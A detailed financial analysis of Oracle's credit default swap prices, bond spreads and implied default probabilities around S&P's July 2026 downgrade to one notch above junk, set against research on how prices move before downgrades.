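Oracle's shares were near $140 when Spinel Capital published a note on Saturday 11 July. They fell about 10% over the next week, with more than half of the drop on Thursday 16 July. The Next Web linked that day's drop to bond investors starting to price Oracle's debt closer to junk. That shift can't fully explain the drop, because Oracle's bonds had already traded at junk-like yields in December.

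On Friday 17 July the cost of five-year protection rose by about 10 bp to 198.23 bp, the highest close on record but only 0.05 bp above the previous high in March. 赵 attributes the day's fall in technology shares to Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had released that week. Investors worried that it could take business from OpenAI.

Cheaper AI models threatened Oracle's lenders indirectly, through OpenAI. If customers can get similar results for less, OpenAI has to cut its prices or lose business, and either leaves it with less money to pay Oracle. Investors would also be less willing to cover OpenAI's losses in the meantime. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* describes a broader concern that low-cost Chinese models that anyone can download could make supplying computing power less profitable. Cheap models could also help Oracle, since they still need computers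 to run on and low prices encourage people to use more AI. That week's prices suggest that investors were more worried about the damage to Oracle's business than encouraged by the possible extra demand.

The selling continued on Monday 20 July. CDS on Oracle touched 203 bp during the day, according to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 in *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象* (2026). Spreads widened by about 9 bp to 205 bp on the 5.7% bond due in 2036, and by about 8 bp to 263 bp on the 6.7% bond due in 2056. Goldman Sachs' trading desk spoke of "signs of panic" among investors who lend to AI companies and named Oracle as the clearest example. The big technology companies were about to publish their results, starting with Alphabet on 22 July, and *오라클 CDS 18년 만에 최고…“AI 투자, 돈으로 못 바꾸나* (서, 2026) describes fears that AI spending would hurt their profits.

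Alphabet added to the pressure on Oracle's debt when it reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since going public in 2004. By 27 July the price of protection against an Oracle default had reached 212 bp according to Axios, or 215 bp according to Financial News' *Big Techs Sink Under Debt in the 'AI Bonanza'* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The figures may come from different days or data providers.

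The wider credit market then improved. Average spreads fell 2 bp in the last week of July, with declines in every sector, according to MNI's *US Credit Weekly*. On 4 August, Ranganathan still gave 215 bp as Oracle's recent high, so the price had probably not risen above that by the end of July. The shares were then at $129, slightly above their 20 July level.

MUFG's chart dated 17 July shows 189 bp, which is below that day's record close but almost the same as the close of about 188 bp on the 16th, so MUFG probably used the previous day's price. The bank took its figures from Bloomberg, not ICE, and providers' estimates can differ, but timing is the more likely explanation because the gap almost equals one day's rise.

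### The downgrade or Kimi K3?

The best breakdown of July's losses is for the 2036 bond, whose spread widened by 30 bp between 8 and 20 July. Of that, 9 bp came on the day of the downgrade, about 12 bp over the six trading days to 17 July, and 9 bp on 20 July, when no agency changed Oracle's rating. On these figures, the downgrade accounts for about a third of the widening.

Share price movements support this reading. A downgrade mainly concerns lenders, and on 9 July Oracle's bonds fell while its shares rose. Doubts about the returns on AI spending affect both lenders and shareholders, and between 16 and 20 July the bonds and shares fell while CDS spreads widened. Because the shares rose when S&P announced the downgrade and fell sharply only a week later, the downgrade seems an unlikely direct trigger for their fall, although TradingKey's *Oracle Shares Fall 4% to One-Year Low* called it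 that.

Investors were also growing warier of other AI borrowers. Conn, in *US Credit Weekly*, noted continued weakness among hyperscalers and chip companies in the week to 17 July, while credit spreads overall widened by only 0.8 bp. MUFG reports that the spread on SpaceX's new ten-year bonds widened from 140 bp at their sale on 23 June to 192 bp on 17 July, an increase that S&P's decision about Oracle can hardly explain. By 27 July, CDS prices for Nvidia, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Broadcom had also reached record highs, according to Financial News.

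The downgrade's effect may still have been larger than 9 bp. S&P acted partway through the trading day, and bonds trade less often than shares, so some investors would have sold on 10 July or later. Funds that limit their holdings of BBB- debt may take weeks to reduce them. S&P's analysts also spoke frankly about Oracle's ratios on a call with investors on 13 July, which may have prompted more selling. If the downgrade caused all of the widening up to 17 July, its effect was about 21 bp. The true figure is probably much nearer to 9 bp, because Kimi K3 and the fall in technology shares came in the same period.

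The two causes also reinforce each other. A lender who thinks OpenAI might fail has more reason to worry when Oracle is one notch above junk. Lindsay Tyler of Morgan Stanley wrote on the day of the downgrade that investors should watch for changes to Moody's rating, according to 财联社. Bad news about AI demand the following week made such a change more likely.

### How much of the rise came before the cut

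A simple measure of anticipation is the share of the total rise in the CDS price that had already happened on the eve of the downgrade:

Share before the cut = (price on 8 July − starting price) ÷ (July peak − starting price)

The price was 36 bp in June 2025, according to AllMind AI. It was 165 to 185 bp on 8 July and peaked at 215 bp. Between 72% and 83% of the rise therefore came before S&P acted, though this share depends on the dates used.

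| Start | End | Share by 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025: 36 bp | Close on 17 July: 198.23 bp | 80% to 92% |
| June 2025: 36 bp | Late July peak: 215 bp | 72% to 83% |
| September 2025: about 46 bp | Late July peak: 215 bp | 70% to 82% |
| Record close on 27 March: 198.18 bp | Late July peak: 215 bp | Below zero |

The September figure comes from the MUFG chart, which appears to show a rise of 143 bp to its July level of 189 bp.

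The first three rows show that CDS buyers were paying for most of the risk before S&P cut the rating. They don't show that those buyers expected a downgrade, since the price also rose because Oracle was borrowing heavily, OpenAI might not pay, and banks and funds wanted a hedge against an AI slump. Part of the rise after 8 July was also unrelated to S&P. Using the July peak as the end point makes the share of the rise that came before the downgrade look larger. Measured against the record of 384.87 bp that BriefTea reported for 4 December 2026, the price on 8 July was only about 40% of the way up.

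The formula is useless if it starts from the March record, because the price on 8 July was 13 to 33 bp below that record. Even so, fifteen weeks before the downgrade, investors were already paying as much for protection as they did a week after it. By the end of March, the price had already made 91% of its rise from June 2025 to the July peak. Comparing the March and July records leaves out the spring, when the price fell by more than 40 bp and then partly recovered. An investor who bought protection in late March because a downgrade looked likely would therefore have had a loss the day before it happened.

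In the bond market, a smaller share of the widening came before the cut. The 2036 bond's spread was 145 bp in February, 175 bp just before the cut and 205 bp on 20 July, so only half of the widening came before the cut. Measuring from the 105 bp that Oracle paid on its ten-year notes in September raises the share to about 70%, similar to the lower CDS estimates. February is a poor starting point for the same reason as March, though with the opposite effect, because Oracle had just published its funding plan and investors were unusually relaxed.

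The size of the reaction on 9 July contains information too, though less than it seems. Suppose investors thought a cut had probability *p*, and that it would add *E* basis points to the spread compared with no cut. The spread already includes *p* × *E*, so when the cut comes it widens by the rest:

Reaction = (1 − *p*) × *E*

The 9 bp reaction implies a full effect of 13.5 bp if investors had given the cut a one-third probability beforehand, and 36 bp if they had given it three quarters. A small reaction can therefore mean either that investors expected the cut or that they thought one notch made little difference. The second explanation has some support, because CreditSights judged in January that Oracle's bonds already traded two notches below their BBB rating. Investors who had priced the bonds that way had less reason to reprice them when S&P cut the rating by one notch.

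### What research finds about prices before downgrades

Hull, Predescu and White (2004), in *The Relationship Between Credit Default Swap Spreads, Bond Yields, and Credit Rating Announcements*, compared a broker's CDS prices for many companies from 1998 to 2002 with announcements by Moody's. Spreads widened before downgrades, negative outlooks and reviews for downgrade, in which Moody's announces that it may soon cut a rating. Once the announcement came, only the reviews brought a significant further rise.

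Hull, Predescu and White also measured how often a large rise in a CDS price came before a downgrade. They found that 42.6% of downgrades followed a price change in the largest quarter, compared with the 25% expected if prices contained no information. CDS prices therefore helped to predict downgrades, but more than half of the downgrades did not follow a large rise.

Later work broadly confirms that prices move early. *Informational Efficiency of Credit Default Swap and Stock Markets* (Norden and Weber, 2004) looked at all three agencies from 2000 to 2002 and found that both CDS and share prices anticipated downgrades. *The Impact of Credit Rating Announcements on Credit Default Swap Spreads* (Finnerty, Miller and Chen, 2013) used data from 2001 to 2009, including the financial crisis, and found that CDS prices still helped to estimate the chance of a negative rating event.

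But even when prices have moved in advance, they can move again at a rating announcement. Micu, Remolona and Wooldridge (2006) found in *The Price Impact of Rating Announcements* that announcements affected CDS prices even when an earlier one had pointed the same way. The effect was greatest for small companies, those rated near the border with junk and those on which the agencies disagreed. Oracle isn't small, but it met the other two conditions after 9 July. Using daily bond prices, May (2010) found in *The Impact of Bond Rating Changes on Corporate Bond Prices* that bonds lose value over the two days around a downgrade, as Oracle's did.

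Shareholders also appear to learn from CDS prices. Chava, Ganduri and Ornthanalai (2019), in *Do Credit Default Swaps Mitigate the Impact of Credit Rating Downgrades?*, found that a company's share price reacts 44% to 52% less to a downgrade if CDS trade on its debt. Oracle had the most heavily traded CDS of any US company in March 2026, which may help explain why its shares barely dipped on 9 July, though it can't explain why they rose.

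Oracle fits the research only loosely. Protection cost 155.7 bp on 11 June in Mutua's report, so it rose by roughly 10 to 30 bp in the last four weeks before the cut. But it fell overall between late March and the cut, so a study covering that whole period would have found no anticipation. The large increase had come between September and March, much earlier than the weeks or months that such studies usually examine. That increase looks more like a reassessment of Oracle as a borrower than a bet on S&P's next decision.

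MUFG called the downgrade unexpected, even though the outlook had been negative for a year. A negative outlook means S&P sees at least a one-in-three chance of a cut, usually within two years for an investment-grade company. Investors therefore knew that a downgrade was possible but not when it would come. S&P's earlier leverage forecast, as reported by PPC Land, already exceeded the limit for a BBB rating, yet the agency had left the rating unchanged. It also kept the negative outlook until the day of the cut and gave no sign of using CreditWatch, its equivalent of a Moody's review. Hull, Predescu and White found that much of the news reaches investors through such reviews, so the downgrade itself was more of a surprise without one.

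S&P warned of a possible downgrade before traders showed much concern. It gave Oracle a negative outlook in July 2025, when protection on Oracle's debt still cost less than 50 bp. The CDS price began its long climb about two months later, after the OpenAI contract, and traders then reacted to Oracle's borrowing much faster than S&P changed its rating. Spinel Capital argues that the CDS market repriced Oracle first and that S&P followed nine months later, which is true of the rating but not of the outlook.

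## How close Oracle's spreads were to junk levels

S&P kept Oracle one notch above junk, but Oracle's ten-year yield of about 6.5% was closer to the BB range than to the BBB average, according to a Bloomberg comparison that The Next Web reported on 16 July. George Catrambone, head of fixed income at DWS Americas, told Bloomberg that investors wanted a premium because they weren't sure AI revenue would justify the debt.

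Oracle's raw yield looked worse than that. BBB bonds yielded 5.40% on average on 9 June (YCharts, *US Corporate BBB Effective Yield*, 2026), and BB bonds yielded 5.89% on 9 July (FRED, *ICE BofA BB US High Yield Index Effective Yield*, 2026). Oracle was paying about 0.6 percentage points more than the average BB borrower. That was roughly halfway from the BB yield to the B yield, which was 7.12% in late June (FRED, *ICE BofA Single-B US High Yield Index Effective Yield*, 2026). In mid-December, when Oracle's 2035 notes yielded 5.9%, they were only about a fifth of the way from BB to B.

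But most junk bonds mature much sooner than Oracle's ten-year bonds, which makes the gap in yields look larger than it should. Spreads are a better comparison, though they need some correction too.

### What investment-grade and junk borrowers paid

MSIM's *High Yield Market Monitor* (2026), a quarterly review from Morgan Stanley's fund-management business, gives averages for 30 June, nine days before the downgrade.

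| Bonds | Average spread (bp) | Average yield | Average maturity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All investment grade | 74 | 5.20% | 10.5 |
| BB | 164 | 6.07% | 5.0 |
| B | 299 | 7.34% | 4.6 |
| CCC and lower | 970 | 13.96% | 3.7 |
| All junk | 275 | 7.15% | 4.8 |

The BB yield differs from FRED's because the two account differently for a borrower's right to repay early. The spreads are option-adjusted, meaning the index publisher removes the value of that right.

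These averages hardly changed in the first three weeks of July. IR+M, using Bloomberg's indexes, put the investment-grade spread at 74 bp and the junk spread at 264 bp on the eve of the downgrade, and at 77 and 267 bp two weeks later. ICE's junk index includes slightly different bonds, so its spread was slightly different, at 270 bp on 9 July, according to *High Yield Sat at 270 Basis Points on July 9* (2026).

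The BBB average was probably about 95 bp in mid-July. It was 93 bp in late May, according to Convex's *BBB Spread vs High Yield Spread* (2026), and 99 to 100 bp in the first week of September, according to FRED's *ICE BofA BBB US Corporate Index Option-Adjusted Spread* (2026). Henderson's *IG Fixed Income Recap* (2026) also supports the estimate, reporting that BBB industrial companies paid 34 bp more than A-rated ones in July. If the investment-grade market were half A and half BBB, BBB bonds would pay 17 bp more than the overall average, which was 78 bp at the end of the month, for a total of 95 bp.

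The BBB average combines BBB+, BBB and BBB-, so it is a slightly low benchmark for Oracle, which S&P rates BBB-. Dividing the 69 bp gap between the BBB and BB averages evenly over three notches gives about 118 bp for BBB- and 141 bp for BB+. The true BBB- figure may be a little lower, because spreads usually rise faster at lower ratings. Oracle's 2036 bond closed at 184 bp on the day S&P cut the rating, at least 65 bp above the BBB- estimate.

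### Measuring the distance to junk

A simple ratio shows where Oracle stood between a safer group of borrowers and a riskier one:

Distance covered = (Oracle's spread − safer average) ÷ (riskier average − safer average)

A result of 0% means Oracle paid the same spread as the safer group, and 100% means it paid the same as the riskier one. On 20 July the spread on the 2036 bond was 205 bp. MUFG put the investment-grade average at 76 bp and the junk average at 267 bp on 17 July, the previous trading day. Oracle's spread was therefore 129 bp above the investment-grade average, which is 68% of the 191 bp gap between the two averages.

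The result is much higher when the two groups are BBB and BB bonds. Oracle's spread was 110 bp above the BBB average, while the gap between the BBB and BB averages was only 69 bp. Oracle was therefore 159% of the way from the BBB average to the BB average, which means it was paying a wider spread than the average BB company.

| Date | Oracle's ten-year spread (bp) | Investment grade to junk | BBB to BB |
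|---|---|---|---|
| End of January | about 175 | – | about 100% |
| 2 February | 145 | – | about 63% |
| 8 July | 175 | 53% | 116% |
| 17 July | about 196 | 63% | 146% |
| 20 July | 205 | 68% | 159% |

The winter comparison is rougher because the BBB and BB figures come from different months. TwentyFour Asset Management put the BBB average at about 95 bp in early February, but the closest BB figure by date is 174 bp on 23 April, from YCharts' *US High Yield BB Option-Adjusted Spread* (2026).

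On the scale from investment grade to junk, an average BBB company would score 10%, because BBB bonds pay a little more than investment-grade bonds as a whole. Oracle scored 53% on 8 July and 68% on 20 July, so about three-quarters of the move from 10% to 68% came before S&P downgraded it. Just before the downgrade, its ten-year spread was 80 bp above the BBB average, the same as at the end of January.

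Credit default swaps (CDS) give a similar but slightly lower result. MUFG listed a CDS index of investment-grade companies at 51 bp and one of junk companies at 306 bp. Oracle's record close of 198 bp on 17 July was 58% of the way from the first to the second. MUFG's figure for Oracle, 189 bp, was probably from the day before and gives 54%. If the indexes were at similar levels on 8 July, Oracle's estimated CDS price that day, 165 to 185 bp, was 45% to 53% of the way.

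### The average junk bond is not a typical one

Oracle can be only two-thirds of the way to junk on one scale and well past BB on another because a small group of very risky companies raises the junk average. By market value, MSIM reports, 59.8% of the junk index is BB, 31.7% is B and 8.5% is CCC or lower. Multiplying each share by its average spread gives the index spread:

0.598 × 164 + 0.317 × 299 + 0.085 × 970 ≈ 275 bp

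The lowest tier makes up less than a tenth of the market but contributes about 82 bp, or 30%, of the 275 bp average spread. Without it, the average would be 211 bp, only 6 bp above the spread on Oracle's 2036 bond on 20 July.

An average BB bond would score only about 45% on the scale from investment grade to junk. Oracle scored higher, at 53% on 8 July and 68% on 20 July. BB is the better benchmark for a possible fallen angel because a company downgraded from BBB- to BB+ joins the safest part of the junk market.

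If BB companies were also about 45% of the way between the two CDS indexes, protection on a BB company would cost around 166 bp. Oracle's 198 bp was above that estimate, and its price on 8 July was probably about the same as the estimate or slightly higher.

Comparing Oracle only with other technology companies makes its bonds look safer. MUFG put average spreads at 83 bp for investment-grade technology bonds and 340 bp for junk ones. Oracle's 196 bp on 17 July was 44% of the way between them. But the bank noted that investors were marking down traditional software companies because AI agents might take their business. The junk technology average may therefore reflect a threat that has little to do with Oracle's data-centre debts, so Oracle's bigger gap from that average doesn't mean that lenders trusted it more.

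### Ten-year bonds and five-year bonds

The 2036 bond had almost ten years left in July, about twice as long as the average BB bond. PIMCO's *US Corporate Issuers Can Digest Higher Refinancing Costs* (2026) explains that junk companies generally borrow for shorter periods because their investors are much less comfortable with long maturities than investors in investment-grade debt are. Because longer loans carry higher spreads, a direct comparison with BB bonds makes Oracle look riskier than it is.

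To correct for the difference in maturity, we can estimate the spread on an Oracle bond with five years left. When Oracle sold five-year and ten-year notes on the same day in February, the ten-year notes paid 30 bp more. On 17 July the gap between SpaceX's five-year and ten-year bonds was 50 bp, according to MUFG's figures. Subtracting 30 to 50 bp from Oracle's ten-year spread gives a five-year estimate of 155 to 175 bp for 20 July, close to the BB average of 164 bp. The estimate for 8 July is 125 to 145 bp, below the BB average but well above the BBB average.

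CDS prices suggest these estimates are too low. Five-year protection on Oracle touched 203 bp on 20 July, 财联社 reported. In data S&P Global published in the spring, the CDS price never exceeded Oracle's five-year bond spread by more than 18 bp. If that limit still held, the bond spread was at least 185 bp on 20 July. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 147 to 167 bp for 8 July. Investors therefore probably saw Oracle's five-year debt as a little safer than average BB debt before the downgrade, and as about equally risky or slightly riskier by 20 July.

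The mismatch is mainly with the junk benchmark, and changing the investment-grade one makes little difference. Investment-grade bonds with seven to ten years to maturity had a spread of 89 bp in May, according to YCharts' *US Corporate 7-10 Year Option-Adjusted Spread* (2026). Using that figure instead of 76 bp lowers Oracle's result on 20 July from 68% to 65%.

Comparing yields has another problem, because a bond's yield includes the Treasury yield for the same maturity. On 15 July the ten-year Treasury yielded 4.55% and the five-year 4.26%, according to IR+M. That difference explains about half of the 0.6 percentage points by which Oracle's yield exceeded the BB average. The other half comes from Oracle's higher spread, and is about how much more lenders would charge to lend for another five years. After adjusting for both effects of the longer maturity, Oracle was paying roughly what a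 BB company would pay, as Bloomberg's comparison suggested.

Oracle's longest bonds looked closest to junk, but the comparison is least reliable for them because hardly any junk bonds have such long maturities. On 20 July the spread on the 2056 bond was 263 bp, 98% of the way from the investment-grade average to the junk average. Only 12% of the US junk market matures in 2034 or later, according to MSIM. The 98% figure therefore reflects both Oracle's credit risk and the added risk of any thirty-year loan.

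### Reuters' comparison with Alphabet and Amazon

The gap between Oracle's yields and those of its rivals Alphabet and Amazon was much smaller than the figures in a Reuters analysis on 4 August imply. In it, Ranganathan gave yields of 7% to 8% for Oracle and 2.5% to 3.5% for the other two, a difference of 3.5 to 5.5 points.

The lower range is too low even for short dollar bonds, since a two-year Treasury yielded 4.27% on 29 July, according to IR+M. The figures may be coupons on bonds the companies sold when interest rates were lower, or yields on bonds in another currency, such as the euro. Neither would be comparable with the current yield on an Oracle dollar bond.

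The upper range fits only Oracle's longer bonds. On 22 July, the ten-year Treasury yielded 4.66% and the 30-year Treasury 5.15%, according to IR+M. Adding Oracle's spreads from two days earlier gives yields of about 6.7% for the 2036 bond and 7.8% for the 2056 bond.

A fairer comparison uses dollar bonds of the same maturity. A ten-year dollar bond at the average spread for investment-grade technology companies, 83 bp, would have yielded about 5.5% on 22 July, 1.2 percentage points less than Oracle's. Alphabet and Amazon have higher ratings than most companies in that group, so the gap between their yields and Oracle's was probably somewhat wider, but well below 3.5 points.

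Oracle's 30-year bond also shows why a yield of 7% to 8% isn't enough to call a bond junk. At 7.8%, it yielded more than the average B bond, which yielded 7.34% at the end of June. A rise of about 0.2 points in five-year Treasury yields over the next three weeks would have narrowed that gap but not closed it. But the Oracle bond's spread was 263 bp, less than the B average of 299 bp. Much of its yield was what investors could earn by lending to the US government for 30 years instead of five.

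Ranganathan's article also reports that five-year CDS on Oracle had recently cost 215 bp, against about 80 bp for its peers. These contracts cover the same period and exclude the Treasury yield, so the 135 bp difference is a more reliable measure of how much riskier investors considered Oracle than its peers.

### Why the junk threshold was easy to reach

Payden & Rygel's *Week Ending* (2026) described junk spreads in mid-July as near the low end of their historical range. A company's spread could therefore reach junk levels without being high by past standards.

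| Bonds | Spread in mid-2026 (bp) | Long-term average (bp) |
|---|---|---|
| BBB | about 95 | 190 |
| BB | 164 | 342 |
| All junk | 275 | 519 |

The long-term figures for BBB and all junk come from YCharts' *US Corporate BBB Option-Adjusted Spread* (2026) and *US High Yield Master II Option-Adjusted Spread* (2026). Against these averages, Oracle's 205 bp spread would have been only 10% of the way from BBB to BB, like that of an ordinary BBB borrower. The averages are higher than what investors demand in a calm year because they include the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic, when spreads were several times their usual level.

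The average junk spread has fallen partly because the mix of companies issuing junk bonds has changed. BB bonds made up a record 54% of Bloomberg's junk index in 2026, up from 30% in 2010, according to PIMCO's *A Growing Divide in Leveraged Finance* (2026). MetLife's *Leveraged Finance Asset Allocation Insights* likewise attributes some of the apparent narrowing to a decade of improvement in the index's companies.

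In 2001 the ICE index was 38% BB, 43% B and 19% CCC or lower. With that mix, its average spread in June 2026 would have been about 375 bp instead of 275, according to a rough estimate from MSIM's figures. The index was 244 bp below its long-term average, and the change in mix since 2001 could explain about 100 bp of that. With the 2001 mix, Oracle's spread of 205 bp would have been 43% of the way from investment grade to junk.

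The average spread on BB bonds was less than half its long-term level. That average includes only BB bonds, so stronger companies can't easily explain why it was so low. Investors were accepting much less extra yield than usual for the same rating.

Low spreads also make the scale between BBB and BB more sensitive. The two groups were 69 bp apart, compared with a long-term difference of 152 bp. A 10 bp rise in Oracle's spread therefore moved Oracle 14 percentage points along the scale, compared with less than 7 normally. The July increase from 116% to 159% came from a rise of only 30 bp.

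Investors were lending to most companies on generous terms, but they still wanted 110 bp more from Oracle than from the average BBB borrower. A general fear of corporate debt can't explain that premium, because it would have raised other companies' spreads too. At the end of July, IR+M's *Monthly Fixed Income Market Update* (2026) put the investment-grade average at 78 bp and the junk average at 279 bp, only 4 and 9 bp higher than a month earlier.

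### The verdict on each measure

| Measure | Oracle | Benchmarks | Distance covered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year yield, mid-July | 6.5% | BBB 5.4%, BB 5.9% | Over 200% | Above BB, but only because of the longer maturity |
| Ten-year spread, 8 July | 175 bp | Investment grade 74 bp, junk 264 bp | 53% | About halfway to the junk average before the downgrade |
| Ten-year spread, 20 July | 205 bp | Investment grade 76 bp, junk 267 bp | 68% | Below the junk average, which very risky companies raise |
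| Ten-year spread, 8 July | 175 bp | BBB 95 bp, BB 164 bp | 116% | Slightly past BB, before correcting for maturity |
| Ten-year spread, 20 July | 205 bp | BBB 95 bp, BB 164 bp | 159% | Well past BB, before correcting for maturity |
| Five-year bond spread, 20 July (estimate) | 155 to 185 bp or more | BB 164 bp | – | At about BB level; the fairest bond comparison |
| Five-year CDS, 17 July | 198 bp | Investment grade 51 bp, junk 306 bp | 58% | Below the junk average, but probably above BB |
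| Ten-year spread among technology companies, 17 July | 196 bp | Investment grade 83 bp, junk 340 bp | 44% | Closer to investment grade, because junk technology spreads were high |
| 30-year spread, 20 July | 263 bp | Investment grade 76 bp, junk 267 bp | 98% | Misleading, because few junk bonds run that long |
| Ten-year spread against long-term averages | 205 bp | BBB 190 bp, BB 342 bp | 10% | An ordinary BBB spread by past standards |
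| Reuters' yield comparison | 7% to 8% | Alphabet and Amazon 2.5% to 3.5% | – | Not a like-for-like comparison |

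## What probability of default the prices implied

By 20 July 2026, traders were pricing Oracle's five-year debt much like that of a BB company. The price of a five-year credit default swap (CDS), which insures against an Oracle default, touched 203 basis points (bp) that day, according to 财联社. At that price, the standard formula gives a 15.6% chance that Oracle would default by mid-2031. Investors probably expected a lower chance, somewhere between 3% and 11%, because the formula treats the whole price as default risk, while part of it rewards the seller for taking the risk, on top of covering expected losses.

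### From a spread to a probability

A CDS is fairly priced when the buyer's expected payments are worth as much as the expected payout. *Defining, Estimating and Using Credit Term Structures. Part 3* (2009) gives this as the basic pricing rule.

At 203 bp, insuring $10 million of Oracle debt costs $203,000 a year, and with the usual 40% recovery rate a default would pay $6 million. The two sides balance if the chance of default in a year is $203,000 ÷ $6 million, or about 3.4%. As a formula:

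Yearly default rate ≈ CDS spread ÷ (1 − recovery rate)

If that rate stays constant, the chance that Oracle survives for five years is *e* to the power of minus five times the rate, where *e* is about 2.718. The chance of default is the remainder:

Five-year default probability = 1 − *e*^(−5 × yearly default rate)

Dividing Oracle's spread of 0.0203 by a loss on default of 0.6 gives an annual default rate of 0.0338, or 3.38%. The implied probability of default over five years is 1 − *e*^(−0.169), or 15.6%. Multiplying 3.38% by five gives 16.9%, which is too high because a company that defaults in the second year can't default again in the fourth.

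The table applies the formula, with a 40% recovery rate, to other dates and to the two CDS indexes that MUFG listed on 17 July.

| Contract | Price (bp) | Yearly default rate | Five-year probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, June 2025 | 36 | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Oracle, 11 June 2026 | 156 | 2.6% | 12.2% |
| Oracle, 8 July 2026 (estimate) | 165 to 185 | 2.8% to 3.1% | 12.8% to 14.3% |
| Oracle, 20 July 2026 (intraday high) | 203 | 3.4% | 15.6% |
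| Oracle, 4 December 2026 | 385 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| Investment-grade index, July 2026 | 51 | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| Junk index, July 2026 | 306 | 5.1% | 22.5% |

Spinel Capital made the same calculation for a price of about 198 bp and described the result as "low-to-mid teens". The formula gives 15.2%.

The yearly rate is the least reliable part of the table because the formula assumes the same default risk every year. At the end of May, Oracle had far more cash than bonds due within a year, so a default before mid-2027 was much less likely than one in 2030, after several more years of borrowing. Investment-grade companies usually follow this pattern. In S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025), 0.21% of companies rated BBB- defaulted within one year and 2.40% within five, more than eleven times as many.

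### The recovery rate is a guess

Changing the assumed recovery rate while keeping the price at 203 bp changes the answer a great deal.

| Assumed recovery rate | Yearly default rate | Five-year probability | Expected loss over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% | 11.9% | 9.5% |
| 40% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 9.3% |
| 60% | 5.1% | 22.4% | 9.0% |

At a given CDS price, a higher assumed recovery rate implies a higher probability of default. If creditors would get back 60 cents on the dollar, the CDS buyer is paying 203 bp a year for a payout of only 40 cents, which is a fair price only if the payout is fairly likely. The last column, which multiplies the probability by the share of the debt lost, barely changes. A CDS price therefore gives much better information about expected losses than about the probability of default.

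Creditors could recover a lot from Oracle's old software business, but little from the data centres it leases. Recovery also depends on which creditors are paid first, and Oracle's ordinary bonds carry no claim on specific assets. When the Australian company AxsessToday defaulted in 2018, bondholders with such a claim got all their money back, while those without one got about 34% (Sheridan, 2026, *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings*).

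### How often similar companies have defaulted

S&P counts how many companies with each rating defaulted over the following years. Its average default rates for 1981 to 2024 are far below the 15.6% implied for Oracle. The last column below shows the CDS price that would just cover losses at the historical rate, calculated by using the formula in reverse.

| S&P rating | Defaulted within five years | Price that would cover the losses (bp) |
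|---|---|---|
| BBB | 1.09% | 13 |
| BBB- | 2.40% | 29 |
| BB+ | 2.90% | 35 |
| BB | 5.05% | 62 |
| BB- | 8.28% | 104 |
| B+ | 12.88% | 165 |
| B | 14.69% | 191 |
| B- | 22.03% | 299 |

S&P's newer study, which adds data for 2025, puts the default rate for BBB- slightly lower, at 2.31%, according to Sheridan. Oracle's implied probability on 20 July was almost seven times that.

Matching price-implied default probabilities to the ratings in the table can't show that Oracle belongs in junk, because the same method puts the average company in the investment-grade index there too. That company's implied probability of 4.2% falls between BB+ and BB. Oracle's would correspond to a B rating, five notches below its actual one.

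The historical rates cover companies around the world, and American ones have defaulted more often. The five-year rate for BBB+, BBB and BBB- together was 1.73% in the United States and 1.36% globally. On the other hand, S&P counts distressed exchanges, in which creditors accept worse terms from a struggling borrower, as defaults. Sheridan reports that these have been by far the most common kind of default since 2020, but a debt restructuring alone doesn't trigger a CDS on a US company. The events a CDS covers have therefore been rarer than the table suggests, which makes the gap between implied and historical rates even larger.

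An average is also a poor guide to one unusual borrower. S&P Global Ratings warns that its ratings "do not imply a specific probability of default". The French technology company Atos had a BBB+ rating, two notches above Oracle's July rating, three years before it defaulted in 2024.

### Why implied probabilities are too high

The gap between implied and historical default rates exists for almost every company. American investment-grade companies have defaulted at a five-year rate of 1.02%, about a quarter of what the investment-grade index implied in July. For junk companies, the historical rate is 15.72%, and the index implied 22.5%, or 1.4 times as much. The companies in the indexes don't exactly match those in S&P's count, but the pattern is clear enough to show that the gap is proportionally larger for safer borrowers.

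Economists call the number from the formula a risk-neutral probability. It is the chance of default at which a seller who wanted no reward for taking risk would break even. Real sellers want a reward for that risk. At 203 bp, someone who insures $10 million of Oracle debt needs almost thirty years of payments to make up for a single default. A seller with hundreds of small positions can absorb that loss more easily, but defaults tend to cluster in recessions and financial crises, when the seller's other investments are also losing money.

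Oracle would be most likely to default if OpenAI could no longer raise money, and by then technology shares would probably have fallen a long way. A loss then hurts more than the same loss in a good year, so sellers of default insurance charge more to cover it.

Sellers also want payment for holding a contract that may be hard to get out of. This premium was probably small for Oracle's heavily traded CDS and larger for its bonds. Banks may push the price up too. *Dirac Processes and Default Risk* (2015) points out that buying protection can reduce the capital regulators require a bank to hold, which gives the bank a reason to pay more than the expected loss.

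To measure the gap, researchers need an estimate of the actual chance of default. Berndt, Douglas and colleagues (2004), in *Measuring Default Risk Premia from Default Swap Rates and EDFs*, used the expected default frequencies that Moody's KMV calculates for each company. They compared these estimates with CDS prices for 69 companies in three industries and found a strong link.

Estimates of the gap vary widely. Joost Driessen's 2005 study of corporate bonds found that investors priced in about six times the actual default probability. A 2018 study by Berndt, Douglas, Duffie and Ferguson put the price at about twice the expected loss. The estimates differ partly because the gap isn't stable. *Corporate Credit Risk Premia*, a summary of the 2018 study in the Review of Finance, reports that the gap varied substantially over time and between bonds. Most of the variation reflected measurable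 factors such as credit ratings, expected swings in share prices, how easy the debt was to trade and which investors held it.

Berndt and Helwege (2017), in *How Does Low for Long Impact Credit Risk Premiums?*, likewise explained more than 80% of the variation, using the risk of many companies defaulting together, errors in estimating expected losses, and how easily CDS traded. The role of joint default risk supports the idea that sellers charge extra for losses that come at bad times.

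These multiples give a rough range for the chance that investors actually had in mind.

| Adjustment to the 20 July figure of 15.6% | Five-year probability |
|---|---|
| Yearly rate divided by six (Driessen) | 2.8% |
| Gap as large as for the investment-grade index | 3.8% |
| Yearly rate divided by two (Berndt and colleagues, 2018) | 8.1% |
| Gap as large as for the junk index | 10.9% |

The lowest figure is close to the historical default rate for BB+ and only slightly above the rate for BBB-. If that figure is right, investors nearly agreed with S&P about Oracle's chance of default but demanded high compensation for the risk. If the 8.1% figure is right, they saw Oracle as a BB- company. The CDS price alone isn't enough to determine which figure is right.

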